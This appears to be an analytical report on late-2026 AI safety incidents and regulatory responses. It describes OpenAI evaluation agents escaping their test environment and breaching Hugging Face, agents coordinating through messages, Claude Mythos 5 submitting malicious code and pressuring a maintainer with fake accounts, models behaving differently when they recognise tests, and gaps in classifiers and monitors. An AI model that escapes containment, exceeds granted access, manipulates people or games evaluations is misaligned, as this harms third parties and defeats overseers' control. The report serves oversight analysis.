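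The failed link was therefore the mitigation itself, which was missing from one route to the model. Under the older edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers should verify both that a control works and that it is in place. Anthropic had put thousands of hours into checking that the classifier worked. Checking that it is in place takes much less effort. Each day, a company can use every route to send a request that the classifier should block, then check that the request is blocked and logged.

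The same platforms had another failure in April, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included access to Claude Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic closed the route on the day it confirmed the problem, and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. It says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps.

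### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a hacking test they were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

#### The threat that the environment was built for

OpenAI's technical report lists three risks that the environment's network controls were meant to address: uncontrolled traffic to the outside, the use of forbidden destinations, and poor records of what a model did online. The list covers the result fairly well, since uncontrolled traffic did occur, but it does not include an attacker. OpenAI had not planned for many agents that share discoveries, divide up the work and attack the controls. It now advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

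At least one employee had thought about part of this. On 1 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI's technical staff told a conference that models might attack the systems they run on, intentionally or not. OpenAI had also seen warnings of its own:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled July's alert did not know how much this mattered |
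| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software service and overloaded it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face a day later |

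Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained in a multistate letter that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its isolated environment was in fact isolated. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it had tested the environment and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. That is a fair defence of the original tests, because no test can rule out every unknown flaw, but it is less convincing for the decision on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents in this evaluation had seized the service that connected them to outside software, and within two days the agents had found another way through it.

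#### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI had switched off its normal cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable. Its monitors for the models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that giving a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. In its account of Astra, OpenAI says that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident.

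The claim about monitoring is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one and let the run continue. If 5 percent of runs attacked infrastructure without the safeguards, the hundredfold fall would still leave 0.05 percent, or 50 runs in every 100,000. Because these agents shared their discoveries, one successful attack could have enabled many others.

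Refusals would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning would not have to. OpenAI now requires monitoring on evaluations like this one. It is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which addresses an earlier step in the pathway. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

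#### Was it Critical?

OpenAI's framework requires further development to stop when a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

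Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models appeared to have crossed the threshold. Nolan (2026) also reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Johnston had doubts about "all severity levels", because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most serious kinds. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. In August, it wrote that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. Sol took part in the intrusion, but a more capable research model carried out most of it, and OpenAI's statement did not mention that model separately.

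The second definition doesn't depend on severity levels, and it fits the incident better. OpenAI concluded in its own technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI could reply that the threshold describes one model, while the incident involved a large group of agents that benefited from passwords other people had left exposed online. Those are reasonable arguments against a firm Critical rating, but they are less convincing against "cannot rule out", the standard OpenAI applied to Astra on 7 August.

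OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and later reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models. But it took these steps in response to the intrusion, and the Critical threshold was supposed to trigger them earlier. Johnston also returned to the February dispute. He asked, if GPT-5.3-Codex needed no misalignment safeguards because it lacked autonomy, where the safeguards were for a model that had worked alone for days.

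### Claude Mythos 5 in the British test

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, a version of its model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. In July, the AI Security Institute tested it with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In its October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

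The model may have taken the whole situation for an exercise, which might excuse its behavior. The institute tested this by replaying the scenario, and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so knowing this did not reliably stop it from attacking.

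Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to measure. Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of the runs it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the runs as tests, the measured rate is 10 percent. If a later version recognises three-quarters of them, the measured rate falls to 5 percent, even though the model is just as dangerous outside a test.

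In a later system card, Anthropic says it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in the August risk report because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The British test was one of several such incidents that summer, so it wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic also said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Claude reviewed the report, and Anthropic published the review, which described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

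The failure here was in the list of threats. The report has three threat models, listed in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and cyber misuse is not one of them, so evidence about hacking could affect only the misalignment rating. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. That argument might justify a low rating for cyber misuse, but leaving out the category means there is nowhere to record who might use such a model for hacking, or what would stop them. The British test doesn't fill that gap, because it measured what the model did on its own initiative, not what it would do on a criminal's orders.

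Anthropic's response, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, deals mainly with testing. The company has extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weak protections. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

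### What one incident can show

A single incident can refute a general claim. The two companies' disclosures of these failures showed that OpenAI's test environment had not been isolated and that Anthropic's classifiers had not covered all its traffic. An incident can also reveal a pathway that a company left off its list, but it is much less useful for estimating how often something happens.

The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard a company looks. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. In August, a fourth case, from January, turned up in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report, so incident counts alone could make a careful company look more dangerous than a careless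 one.

The absence of harm is also weak evidence. If a serious attacker tried to misuse Anthropic's contractor platforms once every five years on average, eleven months would pass without an attempt about 83 percent of the time, whether or not the classifiers were on.

Both the Hugging Face agents and Mythos 5 ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so neither case shows how well those safeguards protect the public. They do provide direct evidence about testing, when developers deliberately remove safeguards from their most capable models.

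### Investigations

The Hugging Face incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Bonta opened an investigation anyway, according to Drecksler (2026), whose newsletter also relies on Politico. He had another source of authority, a binding agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring in which the company made security commitments, including a committee to review each model's safety. More than a dozen states have joined a separate investigation led by Alabama.

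The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Investigators could ask for unpublished records, such as those showing who decided to resume the evaluations on 7 July and what they knew about the earlier warnings. Some lawyers argue, however, that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would apply to a model once it reached customers but not to the tests in which these agents escaped.
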